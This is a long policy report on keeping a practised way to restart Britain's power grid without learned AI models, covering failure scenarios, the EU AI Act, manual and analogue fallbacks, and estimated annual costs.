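An AI service can stop for reasons unrelated to the grid. On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to block all foreign nationals from using two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time (11:21 pm in Madrid) and cited national security without giving details.

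The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July, nearly 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the time working with the company on Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI, another American AI company, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

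The suspension did not affect Anthropic's other models, so customers could switch to an older one. Switching might take minutes for a text-writing tool, but a utility would have to test a replacement before trusting its advice on a live grid, and could not do that in the middle of a restart. Nobody has reported that the suspension affected a power system, and few utilities would have built control-room tools on a model released that month.

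The case still matters to operators outside the United States because the original order targeted users like them. NESO's partner on control-room AI belongs to an American company. A model running on a utility's own computers would be much less exposed to such an order, although the utility might still need the supplier for repairs and updates.

A blackout can also cut a utility off from an AI service that is still working, just as it can cut a microgrid off from its cloud service.

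### One failure in power, telecoms and fuel

The most worrying case is a single AI failure that hits electricity, telecommunications and fuel supply together, because a restart needs all three. A blog summary of NERC's latest risk report, the *2025 RISC Report*, describes electricity, gas, telecoms and water as deeply intertwined. If companies in several of these sectors relied on the same AI model or provider, one fault could also make them all fail at once.

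Sharing an AI service can make it more likely that several sectors lose AI at once. Suppose each of the three sectors has an AI service with a 1% chance of being unavailable during a given emergency. If the services fail independently, the chance of losing all three is one in a million. If they all run on the same underlying service, the chance is one in a hundred. The real figure would lie between the two, depending on how much the sectors share.

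Ordinary software, with no learned model involved, has already failed in this way. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and broadcasters in many countries. The fault spread so widely because so many organisations used the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, one at a time.

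The same event also supports a more sceptical view. Power grids kept running because the equipment that stabilises them from second to second does not run on office computers. Electricity, telecoms and fuel companies also buy many of their systems from different suppliers. As long as their AI mostly forecasts and advises, losing it would make them less efficient but would not stop them. On this view, the danger is real only if companies start using AI for control and the market narrows to a few providers.

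The UK government's *Vision* considers a future in which highly autonomous AI systems operate throughout the energy system. It asks what risks would emerge from their interactions but leaves the question open. It also argues that, without better tools for operators, growing complexity will increase operating errors and supply disruptions, and that AI can help operators detect and respond to threats. An operator that refused AI altogether might therefore have more blackouts to recover from.

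Both arguments can be right, because one is about how often a grid fails and the other is about how hard it is to restart. A model could prevent nine ordinary outages and still make the tenth last for days. Failure and restart are most closely linked if a faulty model causes the blackout, because operators could not then trust that model to guide the restart.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, the main law on AI in critical infrastructure, classes AI as high-risk if its provider intends it as a "safety component" in running certain services, including the electricity supply. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness.

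These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for critical infrastructure by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that AI systems already in use by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030.

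The firm also notes that the rules apply only when a government has designated the company using the AI as a critical entity. A large transmission operator will probably be designated, but the owner of a small anchor generator might not be, even if a whole restoration zone depends on its plant.

The Commission's draft examples exclude most of the AI that grid operators use today:

| Use in an electricity grid | Draft classification | Commission's reasoning |
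|---|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | High-risk | It supports critical functions |
| Protecting a site's perimeter with cameras, radar or drones | High-risk | It directly protects the infrastructure |
| Forecasting demand | Not high-risk | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides |
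| Forecasting imbalances between supply and demand | Not high-risk | It has no direct link to harm |

The distinction between these cases is narrow. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports critical functions, but another of the Commission's examples exempts it when a human operator checks the results to help with a decision. The Commission also accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but does not class such forecasting as high-risk.

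The draft guidelines do not classify a model that recommends a restart order. Its provider could call it an optimisation tool, which would favour exemption. But the amended law also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider intends. A long blackout can endanger both, so there is a reasonable case for treating a model as a safety component if operators could not restart the grid without it. The Commission wrote its draft examples before the amended definition became law, and its final guidelines may settle the question.

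Even a high-risk classification would not guarantee that a utility could restart the grid without AI. The Act lets providers achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, but it does not require a utility to show that it can do the same work with the model switched off. An AI adviser that met every requirement could still be the only source of the restart order.

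## What would keep a restart path independent of AI?

How hard it is to restart a grid without AI depends on what else has failed. A utility that has lost only a forecasting service can carry on almost as usual, but one that distrusts the software in its relays may have to repair equipment before it can energise any lines.

### Four cases of rising severity

Each row of the table adds a failure to those in the rows above it.

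| Failure | What staff can no longer use | What must still work | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI service is gone | Learned forecasts, alarm filters, recommended restart orders | SCADA, EMS, phones and a written restart plan | Control-room staff |
| Staff distrust the control-centre software | Remote control and readings on screens | Governors, relays, local panels, meters, voice links | Substation crews and power-station staff, directed by voice |
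| Telecoms are down | Public phone and mobile networks, the internet | Utility-owned radio, or orders agreed beforehand | Station staff and crews, partly on their own authority |
| Staff distrust the software in field devices | Digital relays, controllers and inverters in their present state | Stored software, spare devices, hand-operated controls | Protection engineers and control technicians |

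Without the AI service, control room staff go back to the written plan and use wider safety margins to make up for poorer forecasts. For example, a generator might be able to accept 12 MW of load in one step. If returning demand never exceeds a model's forecasts by more than 10%, staff can connect blocks forecast at about 10.9 MW. If demand might exceed their own estimates by 50%, they can only connect blocks estimated at 8 MW or less. Restoring 60 MW then takes eight blocks instead of six, which adds 20 minutes if each block takes ten.

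This works only if staff know which figures on their screens come from a model. CISA advises owners to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to put instructions for bypassing an AI system in their emergency plans. A learned alarm filter, for example, would need a switch that brings back the unfiltered list. Some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA suggests that buyers ask whether a product can run without a connection, and that contracts let the operator turn the AI off.

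Operators who distrust the control-centre software can use the methods that American utilities described to FERC, in which crews at substations take instructions by voice. Somebody first has to decide that the screens are wrong, which is difficult when most readings look normal. A utility could name the person who makes that decision and have crews compare the screens with the meters on site. If an attacker has falsified the readings from one substation in ten, crews who check 20 substations at random have an 88% chance of finding at least one false reading. If the attacker has falsified only one in fifty, the chance falls to 33%.

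Random checks can miss a careful attack, so crews should check every breaker on the cranking path and switch it to local control before anyone relies on it. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for going back to systems without AI. Setting them for the whole control centre also makes sense, because managers would probably want to keep using their screens as long as possible during a blackout.

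When public telecoms fail, a utility needs its own links. FERC suggests ranking them beforehand, for example landlines first, then wireless, then satellite phones, and keeping a portable network that can connect by satellite. If every voice link fails, staff can do only what they agreed in advance. Starting a black-start unit and using it to power its own station is fairly safe, since nobody else is involved, and one American utility already plans for its staff to do this without orders. Energising a line to the next substation is riskier, so a crew at the far end must first check that nobody is working on the line and that the breakers beyond it are open.

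Crews could in principle reconnect some customers without talking to anyone, because they can read the island's frequency at any substation with a handheld meter. Suppose six crews each have a different ten-minute slot in every hour. A crew connects one block in its slot, but only if the frequency has stayed between 49.8 and 50.2 Hz for the previous five minutes. The station that regulates frequency corrects it after each block. This would restore at most six blocks an hour and leave islands separate, because joining them takes close coordination between a breaker and a power station. A drill would be needed to show whether crews would follow the rule at night.

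Britain's design for restarting from local generators relies more heavily on telecoms. National Grid ESO's *Organisational, Systems and Telecommunications design stage I* (2020), an early report from the Distributed ReStart project, assumes that data links between the system operator and the distribution operators will be available and that control signals can reach the generators directly. The project's later requirement for 72 hours of backup power at telecoms sites is therefore essential.

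If a crew can't trust the software in a substation's devices, it can reach the site and still not know whether the relays will open a breaker on a fault. Polish staff dealt with a small version of this problem in December 2025, when they reloaded a power plant's controllers from backups. If a restart route has ten substations with 20 digital devices each, and a technician needs half an hour to reload and check each device, the job takes 100 hours of work. Ten technicians would need ten hours, which is longer than a typical substation battery lasts. If engineers had worked out beforehand that the first island needs only 40 of the devices, the same team could finish in two hours, not counting travel.

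The stored copies also have to be clean. If a faulty update went in six months ago and every backup is newer, reloading a backup restores the fault. A utility would also need older versions, stored offline, with each one already tested on a real device.

Buying from several suppliers gives only limited protection, because two islands with different brands of equipment could still share a weakness. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026), Chinese manufacturers make 70–90% of essential grid components, including inverters, batteries and control systems. That range covers a mix of products and does not show how many run the same software. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber Testing for Resilient Industrial Control Systems (CyTRICS)* describes a US government programme in which experts from six national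 laboratories test energy-control equipment and disclose the flaws they find. Such tests can help remove flaws before a blackout, but they cannot show a crew whether someone has tampered with a particular relay.

### A specification for the restart path

A utility could draw eight requirements from these cases. Most already exist somewhere as a rule, official advice or one company's practice. No regulator seems to require all eight or to ask for proof that a restart works without AI.

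| Requirement | Already required | Only recommended or voluntary | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-start units that start on a command given on site | NERC: a test every three years without grid support | Eight US utilities say they need no SCADA or EMS | A test with every outside data link unplugged |
| Fixed control rules that engineers can inspect | No general rule | CISA: AI-enabled processes should be able to revert to ordinary automation or manual control | A contract term excluding learned models from the path |
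| Utility-owned voice links | NERC: a second voice link, tested monthly | Most utilities in the FERC study want to own their links | Ownership as a condition for the links on the path |
| Longer backup power | EU: 24 hours for key substations and voice links | FERC: more than batteries normally provide | 72 hours at every site on the path |
| Paper plans at substations | NERC: copies in the main and backup control rooms | Some US utilities keep them in vehicles or substations | Dated copies at every site, replaced after each change |
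| Stored known-good device software | NERC: backups for the more important control systems | CISA: a known good state and backups | The same for black-start units, with offline copies |
| Named crews | Training for staff with unusual restart tasks | FERC: plans for extra staff, food and shelter | A named leader and deputies for each site |
| Drills with AI switched off | NERC: yearly restart training | FERC: drills without SCADA or EMS | A yearly drill without any learned model |

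The advice from CISA and its partner agencies is entirely voluntary.

NERC's cybersecurity standards sort control systems into three categories by how much damage their loss could do, and require backups for recovery only for the upper two. Most black-start units and cranking paths fall into the lowest. A control centre therefore has to keep the means to rebuild its software, while a small station needed to restart the grid may not have to. Many owners probably keep copies anyway.

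One utility in the FERC study considered assigning people to particular substations in advance, but others had found such lists difficult to keep up to date and preferred a pool of qualified staff. A pool is also more likely to cover every site. Suppose 20 substations each have one named person, and each person is unavailable 20% of the time. The chance that every site is covered is about 1%, rising to about 85% with two deputies for each site. A pool of 40 people, of whom about 32 are available, would cover all 20 sites almost every time, but its members would have to know every site. A leader and deputies for each substation, backed by a pool, would combine local knowledge with cover.

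Learned models can still be useful to a grid whose restart path doesn't depend on them. CISA recommends sending data outwards for an AI system to use, so that the system has no standing connection back into the control network. A model could then analyse every voltage reading, and its output could inform the control room, but it could not operate a breaker. CISA also states that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. CISA and its partner agencies are less restrictive about other learned models, but they want people to approve important actions, because problems with a model in direct control can grow before operators notice them.

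A utility could check the whole specification by walking one restart path. At each breaker, relay, radio and generator, an engineer would ask what software it runs, who could start it by hand, and what it would do if it lost its data link. The path would fail the check if it included even one learned model that nobody could bypass, such as one that has to approve a password.

### The American study of analogue and manual backups

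In 2019 the US Congress ordered a study that might have shown how far utilities could go back to simpler controls. Senator Angus King and three colleagues had introduced the first version of the bill in 2016, after hackers cut off power in Ukraine. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources argued in its report *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2018) that the attack could have been worse, and that Ukraine still relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. The Senate passed the bill in December 2018, but it did not become law. The committee repeated the argument in a second report, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), and Congress then put the measure into that year's defence act as Section 5726.

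The committee's point was reasonable, but Ukraine's wider grid was still live, so the case provides little evidence about whether manual controls would be enough after a total blackout.

The Senate's 2018 text told the Energy Department to run a two-year pilot in the national laboratories with companies that volunteered. The laboratories were to evaluate ways of isolating the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built systems and physical controls. In an analogue governor, for example, spinning weights move outwards as a turbine speeds up and close its valve through a linkage, so there is no program for an attacker to change. The bill authorised $11.5 million, gave federal agencies no power to write new rules, and exempted the information companies shared from public disclosure.

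The law produced useful work, but the published results do not answer the question about analogue and manual controls. According to the Department of Energy's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 (NDAA)*, a summary of the enacted section, the department also had to set up a working group and develop an engineering strategy. It formed a task force, in which 35 organisations took part according to Industrial Cyber's *DOE highlights work carried out by SEI ETF in advancing state*. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists what the group produced:

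- a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering"
- a searchable matrix of more than 75 security standards
- a model network design, with versions for substations, power stations, distributed energy resources and control centres
- 20 new categories of weakness in industrial control systems

None of these is an assessment of analogue or manual controls. In its text, the Senate had asked for a final report on whether each method studied was feasible. In December 2025 the Department of Energy still listed its final report as "coming soon", three and a half years after it released the engineering strategy. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)*, several other products might still have been drafts when the group disbanded. The laboratories may have learned more than they published, since the disclosure exemption covers what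 companies told them.

The strategy does offer a method that a restart path could use. Cyber-informed engineering means designing equipment so that an attack on its software cannot cause the worst physical damage. For example, engineers can wire the contact of a synchronism-check relay into the circuit that closes a breaker. Even if an attacker controls the software and orders the breaker to close, no current reaches the closing coil while the two networks are out of step. A digital relay has software that also needs protection, but older electromechanical relays do the same job without any. The idea is still spreading. In May 2026, *Improving Cybersecurity Risk Management for Industrial Control Systems through Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Lampe, 2026) presented it as a way to fill a gap in the security controls of NIST, the US standards institute.

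### Automation: necessary, or another weakness?

Analogue governors can hold one generator steady, but they cannot coordinate a battery, a wind farm and a steam turbine. Engineers who want to restart from many small islands argue that people can't coordinate them either. National Grid ESO compared manual and automated plans and found that a distribution company gains almost nothing by running several manual restarts at once, because each extra zone needs its own staff or the work slows down. An automated restoration zone controller removes much of that work, but beyond a certain limit the number of staff needed jumps. National Grid ESO recommended keeping a manual procedure as the fallback.

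Some of the controller's work is also too fast for people to do. In the earlier example of a 30 MVA steam generator taking on 10 MW, frequency falls at about 2.8 Hz per second. A crew could try to switch off a 10 MW load bank on a spoken countdown just as the customers connect. But if they were half a second late, frequency would already have fallen 1.4 Hz, enough to trigger the relays that automatically disconnect customers.

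Sceptics point out that zones with the same controller share its flaws. Suppose there are ten zones and each controller has a 10% chance of failing in a blackout. If the failures are independent, nine zones will work on average, and the chance that fewer than seven do is about 1%. If the failures all come from one software fault, the average is the same, but there is a 10% chance that no controller works. A country planning for a national blackout should worry more about losing all ten than about losing one. National Grid ESO warned that cyber risks will probably grow over time if nobody counters them, partly because restarts will involve new kinds of generator.

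A middle option is fixed local automation that staff can override by hand. It works well when only the AI service is unavailable, provided that the controller contains no learned model and does not need an AI forecast. It is harder to use when staff distrust the control-centre software, because in the British design operators reach the controller through the distribution company's own network software. They would then need an on-site panel to run the controller.

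When telecoms fail, the controller is useful only if its links to the generators and batteries belong to the utility and have their own power. If those links fail too, operators can connect only small blocks of load.

When staff distrust the software in the controller itself, they have to disconnect it and work by hand, which is slower. Suppose the turbine of the 30 MVA generator takes four seconds to match a new load. Each megawatt reconnected at once would then lower frequency by about 0.56 Hz, so staff could reconnect no more than about 1.8 MW at a time if frequency is to stay above 49 Hz. Reconnecting 20 MW of customers would take two steps with the controller and a fast battery, and twelve by hand. At ten minutes a step, that is 20 minutes with the controller and battery, and two hours by hand. The smaller blocks would also mean switching individual streets and villages instead of whole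 substations, which needs more people in the field.

Manual override therefore works as a fallback for only a few zones. Without a working controller, operators would have to restart the most important zones first, such as those that can start a larger power station, and leave the others dark for longer.

Building the automation into the generator or battery resolves part of the dispute. At Redhouse, the grid-forming battery met new load by following its own fixed rule, without the controller. A zone with such a battery needs the controller mainly for slower work, such as keeping enough charge for the next block of load, and people can do that by phone. The design still depends on the battery's software, so a prudent operator would not use the same make of inverter in every zone.

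The override has to be a physical switch. If it works through the controller's own software, an attacker who controls that software can block it. A switch that cuts the controller's outgoing signals leaves the governors, relays and droop settings in control, and staff can test it by throwing it halfway through a restart drill.

### Objections to an independent path

An independent restart path only requires that operators can restore power without a learned model, and they can still follow a model's advice while it works. The model might restore power sooner, and in a cold spell every hour matters, so refusing to use it could slow the restart to guard against a failure that may never come. Suppose a restart takes 12 hours with a good model and 20 hours without one, and the model is missing or wrong in one blackout out of ten. If a utility with no fallback needs 96 hours to improvise when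 the model fails, its restarts average about 20 hours, compared with about 13 for a utility with a practised fallback. A utility that never uses the model takes 20 hours every time.

These numbers are invented, but having both routes helps as long as improvising takes much longer than following a practised plan. With both, staff need to know when to stop following the model, and switching methods halfway through could cause mistakes. One safeguard is to let the model choose among steps but check each one against fixed limits on voltage, frequency and block size. The limits would sometimes rule out an unusual step that was better, which seems acceptable during a restart.

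People also object that unused fallbacks decay. Batteries age, diesel spoils, printed plans go out of date and crews forget how to read the meters. This is probably the strongest objection, given how few of the utilities in the FERC study had drilled without SCADA. The remedy is frequent testing. By a standard rule of thumb in reliability engineering, if a part has a small yearly chance of failing unnoticed, the chance that it is broken when needed is roughly that yearly chance multiplied by half the number of years between tests.

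Suppose a fallback has six parts, such as the radio, the battery and the stored software, and all six must work. Each has a 10% chance a year of failing unnoticed.

| Time between tests | Chance that one part is broken | Chance that all six work |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | About 15% | About 40% |
| One year | About 5% | About 75% |
| One month | About 0.4% | About 97% |

NERC sets a three-year interval for testing black-start units. Testing everything monthly would be unrealistic, but staff can practice many parts of a restart in their ordinary work. Operators could run one shift a month without AI advice, and crews could do routine switching from spoken orders and printed steps, so staff would probably notice if these fallbacks stopped working. CISA argues that keeping people involved in decisions maintains the training they would need in an emergency.

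The most worrying objection is that a hostile AI, or people using one, could attack the fallback too. They would know from published standards that a restart depends on voice orders, printed plans and stored software. CISA expects AI-enabled attacks on industrial systems to increase. The voice link is the most obvious target, because software can now imitate a person's voice well enough to fool a colleague. A false order to close a breaker could damage a generator or kill a line worker.

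Utilities can make such attacks much harder with cheap, old-fashioned methods. Each crew could carry a printed list of four-digit codes, each valid for one order, so a guess would have a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Crews can also call back on a number from the printed plan instead of trusting an incoming call. Nobody can remotely change a sheet of paper in a van or a backup disk in a locked cupboard, so an attacker would have to reach many separate places in person rather than attack one shared online service.

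Some attacks would still get through because they rely on something already on site, such as a flaw planted years earlier in a widely sold inverter or an employee whom the attacker has bribed or deceived. The best protection against these is to have black-start units that differ in make, age and type of control, including at least one that a person can start and hold steady without any software. Old hydroelectric stations with mechanical governors are good candidates, but they are becoming rarer as owners modernise them.

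## What would that independence cost?

Great Britain could probably keep a practised way to restart its grid without AI for £4 million to £24 million a year, or about 14 to 85 pence per household. It already spends about £38 million a year on black-start services, which it would need anyway. Microgrids for hospitals, waterworks and other critical sites would cost far more, perhaps £40 million to £320 million a year.

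The £38 million figure is published. The others are this report's own estimates, based partly on assumed prices, which readers can replace if they have better ones.

### What black start costs anyway

A grid with no learned models would still need generators that can start themselves. Britain's deadlines for restoring customers apply whether or not operators use AI.

NESO spent £37.8 million on restoration services between April 2024 and March 2025, according to its *Annual Balancing Services Spend Report 2024 / 2025* (2025). That was about £1.35 for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households, and about 4% of the £892 million NESO spent on contracted services and trades to keep the grid stable. The average household pays less than this through its bill, because businesses use most of the electricity. The same applies to every per-household figure below, since each is the national cost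 divided by the number of households.

Annual spending can change without any change in capability. Payments to generators for being available rose by 2% that year, but contributions towards their equipment fell by 98%, because NESO usually makes those contributions in the first two years of a contract. Spending on feasibility studies roughly doubled to about £2 million, partly because small local generators can now bid and NESO has to study more sites.

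In December 2025 NESO had 27 generators under contract for restoration, typically for five years. Dividing the year's spending by 27 gives about £1.4 million each, but this is a crude average because the total includes studies and the two figures come from different dates. NESO withholds the details of individual contracts on national security grounds, so outsiders cannot compare what it pays a hydroelectric station with what it pays a battery.

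PJM, the largest American grid, paid $74 million for black start in 2024 and $51 million in 2025, according to the *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. The 2025 figure is about 6 cents per megawatt-hour, or 0.1% of the wholesale cost of power. At that rate, an American household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about 60 cents for it.

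Britain uses very roughly 270 million MWh a year, so it pays about 14 pence per megawatt-hour, two to three times as much as PJM. This doesn't show that PJM buys black start more efficiently, because PJM spreads the cost over three times as much electricity and the two operators may not be buying the same service. In a 2025 filing, PJM quotes its market monitor's view that the fixed payments should cover a station's fixed costs of providing black start, "if any". A station that already has a suitable starter may therefore need little payment.

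Neither figure is the full cost of being able to restart the grid. Network companies pay for relays, substation batteries and training out of their own budgets, and many generators have to pay for their own protection against a long blackout.

### What Distributed ReStart found about cost

The Scottish project that restarted parts of the network from local generators also examined whether doing this nationally would save money. NESO estimated the net present value to 2050, which is future savings minus future costs, with less weight given to later years. The estimate was up to £115 million in 2018 and £145 million in 2020, and the final estimate was £130 million.

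The model behind these figures divided Britain into six zones, assumed that each needed the restart capacity of three providers, and found the cheapest mix of technologies for each zone. Two large changes partly cancelled each other out in the final figure. Assuming that Britain cuts its emissions faster greatly increased the estimated benefit, while better cost data from the trials and suppliers' quotations greatly reduced it. NESO concluded that restarting from local generators would probably cost significantly more than it had estimated in 2018.

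Spread evenly over 28 years at 3.5% interest, £130 million comes to about £7 million a year, or a fifth of what Britain spends on restoration services. The estimate also assumes that costs fall by 2% a year as the technology matures, which would make equipment about 40% cheaper after 25 years. If prices stayed flat, the benefit would be smaller.

The benefit depends heavily on what would happen without the project. The main estimate assumes that local generators would eventually join restarts anyway, but later and less efficiently. If wind and solar farms could not take part in restarts, the benefit would be £249 million. If local generators also could not take part without the project, it would be £693 million, because Britain would have to build new power stations just to restart the grid. NESO warns that the model may not suit such an extreme case.

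All these figures measure savings in buying restart services. They exclude the value of a shorter blackout or of a restart that works without AI, so they aren't evidence for or against an independent path.

The project also estimated some of the costs of a single restoration zone. The automatic controller would probably be the distribution operator's most expensive item, possibly over £1 million. At that price, controllers for 20 zones would cost £20 million or more. NESO gives no detailed total for a whole zone, because local networks differ and companies are at different stages of preparation.

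The cost of preparing the first generator depends on its type. A 30 MW steam station might need up to 6 MW of auxiliary generation to start (20% of its rating) and a load bank of up to 3 MW (10%). A 30 MW hydroelectric station would need only about 30 kW to start and might not need a load bank. NESO expects most owners to rent this equipment, because a contract may last only five years and they might have no use for it afterwards.

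Avoiding AI accounts for almost none of this spending, because a controller that follows fixed rules needs the same links, relays and batteries as one that uses a learned model. The extra cost would come from adding a contract term and testing whether the supplier has met it.

### Pricing the parts of an independent path

Unless a source is named, the unit prices in this part are assumptions in 2025 pounds, meant to be the right order of magnitude.

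**Voice links.** A substation that already has a utility-owned radio might need only a spare set and a larger battery, while a remote one might need a mast, a cable or a satellite terminal. A range of £20,000 to £200,000 per site allows for both. National Grid ESO's own estimates of telecoms costs were for new installations, and it warned that costs would be very different where a company could use equipment it already had.

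Companies also have to decide how much of a shared link's cost to count towards restarting the grid. NESO counted only half the cost of new data links between control rooms, because the links have other uses. Companies could treat a radio network that crews use every day the same way.

**Longer backup power.** If a substation's relays, controls and radio draw 2 kW, they need 16 kWh to run for eight hours and 144 kWh for 72 hours. Instead of buying nine times as much battery, a company could install a small diesel generator, which would burn roughly 60 litres over the 72 hours. The generator might cost £30,000 to £100,000 per site, including a tank, an automatic switch and installation.

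**Crews and drills.** A field worker might cost £400 to £600 a day, including overheads. With four people a day per site, as in the earlier staffing example, 200 British sites would need 800 people, and one full day of practice would cost £320,000 to £480,000. Companies would train existing staff, because keeping 800 people on standby for a blackout would cost tens of millions of pounds a year.

A 2018 study by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory estimated that American microgrids typically cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt. Inflation since then and the exchange rate roughly cancel out, so £2,000 to £4,000 per kilowatt is a reasonable starting estimate for Britain.

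### How much efficiency would operators lose?

Independence could also cost money if AI made the grid cheaper to run and operators had to do without it. Balancing Britain's grid cost £3,093 million in the year to March 2026, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). Much of that goes to paying wind farms to reduce their output when lines are full and paying other power stations to replace it. On 12 March 2026, a windy day when many Scottish lines were out of service, balancing cost £24.8 million. A week later, when there was little wind, it cost £2.5 million.

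If AI could cut these costs by 5%, it would save about £155 million a year. The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. The most comparable published figure is the £30 million a year that the developer claims for NESO's solar forecast.

Keeping an independent restart path would lose very little of this saving, because operators could use AI on ordinary days and practise without it on a few others. One day a year without the solar forecast would cost about £80,000. One 12-hour shift a month without any AI would add up to six days a year and cost about £2.5 million, if AI saved £155 million a year.

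A stricter rule could keep black-start stations out of AI scheduling altogether. If these stations accounted for a tenth of the £155 million, the rule would cost about £15 million a year. It would add little protection if staff can already start the stations by hand and switch them out of AI control. Regular tests would show whether they can, at lower cost.

Companies can also reduce the cost by using one plant for several purposes. NESO's report describes a tender for services starting in 2029 that lets bidders offer restoration, voltage control and grid stability from the same equipment. NESO hopes that buying these services together will lower costs. A plant that earns money from voltage control every day needs a smaller payment for being ready to restart the grid.

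### Package one: keeping a manual route

The first package assumes that Britain has enough black-start units and that its companies could, in principle, restart the grid by hand. It covers the cost of maintaining that ability in practice at 200 substations, or about 16 for each of the 12 local plans that NESO assumes it can start at the same time. The figure of 200 is an assumption because the full restart routes are not public.

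Equipment costs 15% of its purchase price each year. Of that, 10% goes toward replacing it after ten years and 5% goes to upkeep.

| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Planners and trainers at about ten companies, £100,000 each | 20 people: £2.0m | 60 people: £6.0m |
| Crew practice | 800 people for 2 days: £0.6m | 1,600 people for 5 days: £4.8m |
| Backup power | 100 sites at £30,000: £0.5m | 200 sites at £100,000: £3.0m |
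| Voice links | 100 sites at £20,000: £0.3m | 200 sites at £200,000: £6.0m |
| Spare devices and checks on stored software | £0.3m | £1.5m |
| Shifts without AI | 1 day a year: £0.1m | 6 days a year: £2.5m |
| **Total per year** | **£3.8m** | **£23.8m** |

The software row assumes 4,000 digital devices, or 20 per site. In the low case, companies keep 200 spares at £5,000 each, and technicians spend half an hour a year checking the stored software for each device. In the high case, they keep 400 spares at £15,000 each and spend two hours on each check.

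The low total adds about 10% to what Britain spends on restoration services, and the high total about 63%. Much of the high total is for voice links and backup power, which companies may have to install anyway to meet the new deadlines. Independence from AI alone would therefore probably cost closer to the low total, mostly for people's time.

Spending on people would also be the easiest part to cut, because skipped drills are harder to notice than missing equipment, and generators already bought stay in place after a budget cut. If regulators fund this package, they should probably check how many drills companies have held as well as how much equipment they have bought.

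### Package two: microgrids at critical sites

In the low case, the second package costs £500 million to build, for 500 sites with 500 kW each at £2,000 per kilowatt. In the high case, it costs £4 billion, for 1,000 sites with 1,000 kW each at £4,000 per kilowatt. If the equipment lasts 20 years and annual upkeep costs 3% of the purchase price, the total annual cost is 8% of that price. This comes to £40 million to £320 million a year, or £1.43 to £11.43 per household.

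These figures exclude interest. Borrowing at 6% would raise the annual cost of the microgrids by almost half and the equipment costs in package one by about a quarter.

Microgrids can also earn or save money on ordinary days, because a site can use their batteries and solar panels to lower its electricity bill or sell services to the grid. If this covered half the cost, the net cost would be £20 million to £160 million a year. Batteries that trade all day may be nearly empty when a blackout begins, so a site would have to give up some earnings to keep a reserve.

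The sites would total 250 to 1,000 MW, about 1% to 3% of Britain's average demand. Many of them, especially hospitals, already have diesel generators. For those sites, adding fuel storage and a connection for a mobile generator might be cheaper than building a full microgrid.

Microgrids are mainly a way to survive a long blackout, whatever its cause. Their controllers can follow fixed rules without costing noticeably more, so counting a microgrid's full cost as the price of independence from AI would be misleading.

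### What each package does in the four failure cases

The table shows how the cost of package one builds up across the four failure cases described earlier.

| Failure | Package one, cumulative cost per year | What package two adds |
|---|---|---|
| The AI service is gone | £2.1m–£8.5m for planners, trainers and shifts without AI | Little, unless the restart is slow |
| Staff distrust the control-centre software | £3.2m–£16.3m, with crew practice and backup power | Supply for critical sites while crews travel |
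| Telecoms are down | £3.5m–£22.3m, with voice links | Supply for sites whose controls need no outside connection |
| Staff distrust the software in field devices | £3.8m–£23.8m, with spares and stored software | Supply only where staff still trust the microgrid's own devices |

Package one should be enough for the first failure and probably for the second. It is enough for the third only if the utility's own links survive. In the fourth, it would let staff rebuild part of the grid, but the budget doesn't cover technicians to check every device in the country during a blackout. Replacing digital relays with simpler ones would give more protection but cost much more than anything in the table.

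The option in the first row costs the least and covers what may be the most likely failure, since a supplier or a government can cut off an AI service without anyone attacking the grid. A country with little money could start with it.

### What a blackout costs

Press reports gave two early estimates of the economic loss from the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Spain's main employers' federation, the CEOE, put it at about €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of the country's annual output. Analysts at the bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion. Both estimates came within days, too early to measure how much of the lost business companies later made up.

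The loss per unit of missing electricity is more useful for comparing countries. A rough calculation from the pace of Spain's recovery puts the missing electricity there at about 250 GWh, equivalent to a ten-hour blackout of the whole country. Dividing the loss estimates by 250 GWh gives about €6 to €18 per kilowatt-hour, assuming the whole loss fell on Spain. Spanish households normally pay a small fraction of one euro per kilowatt-hour.

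British planners have used a similar figure. In 2013 the consultancy London Economics estimated that losing supply at a winter peak cost customers about £17 per kilowatt-hour, in the prices of the time.

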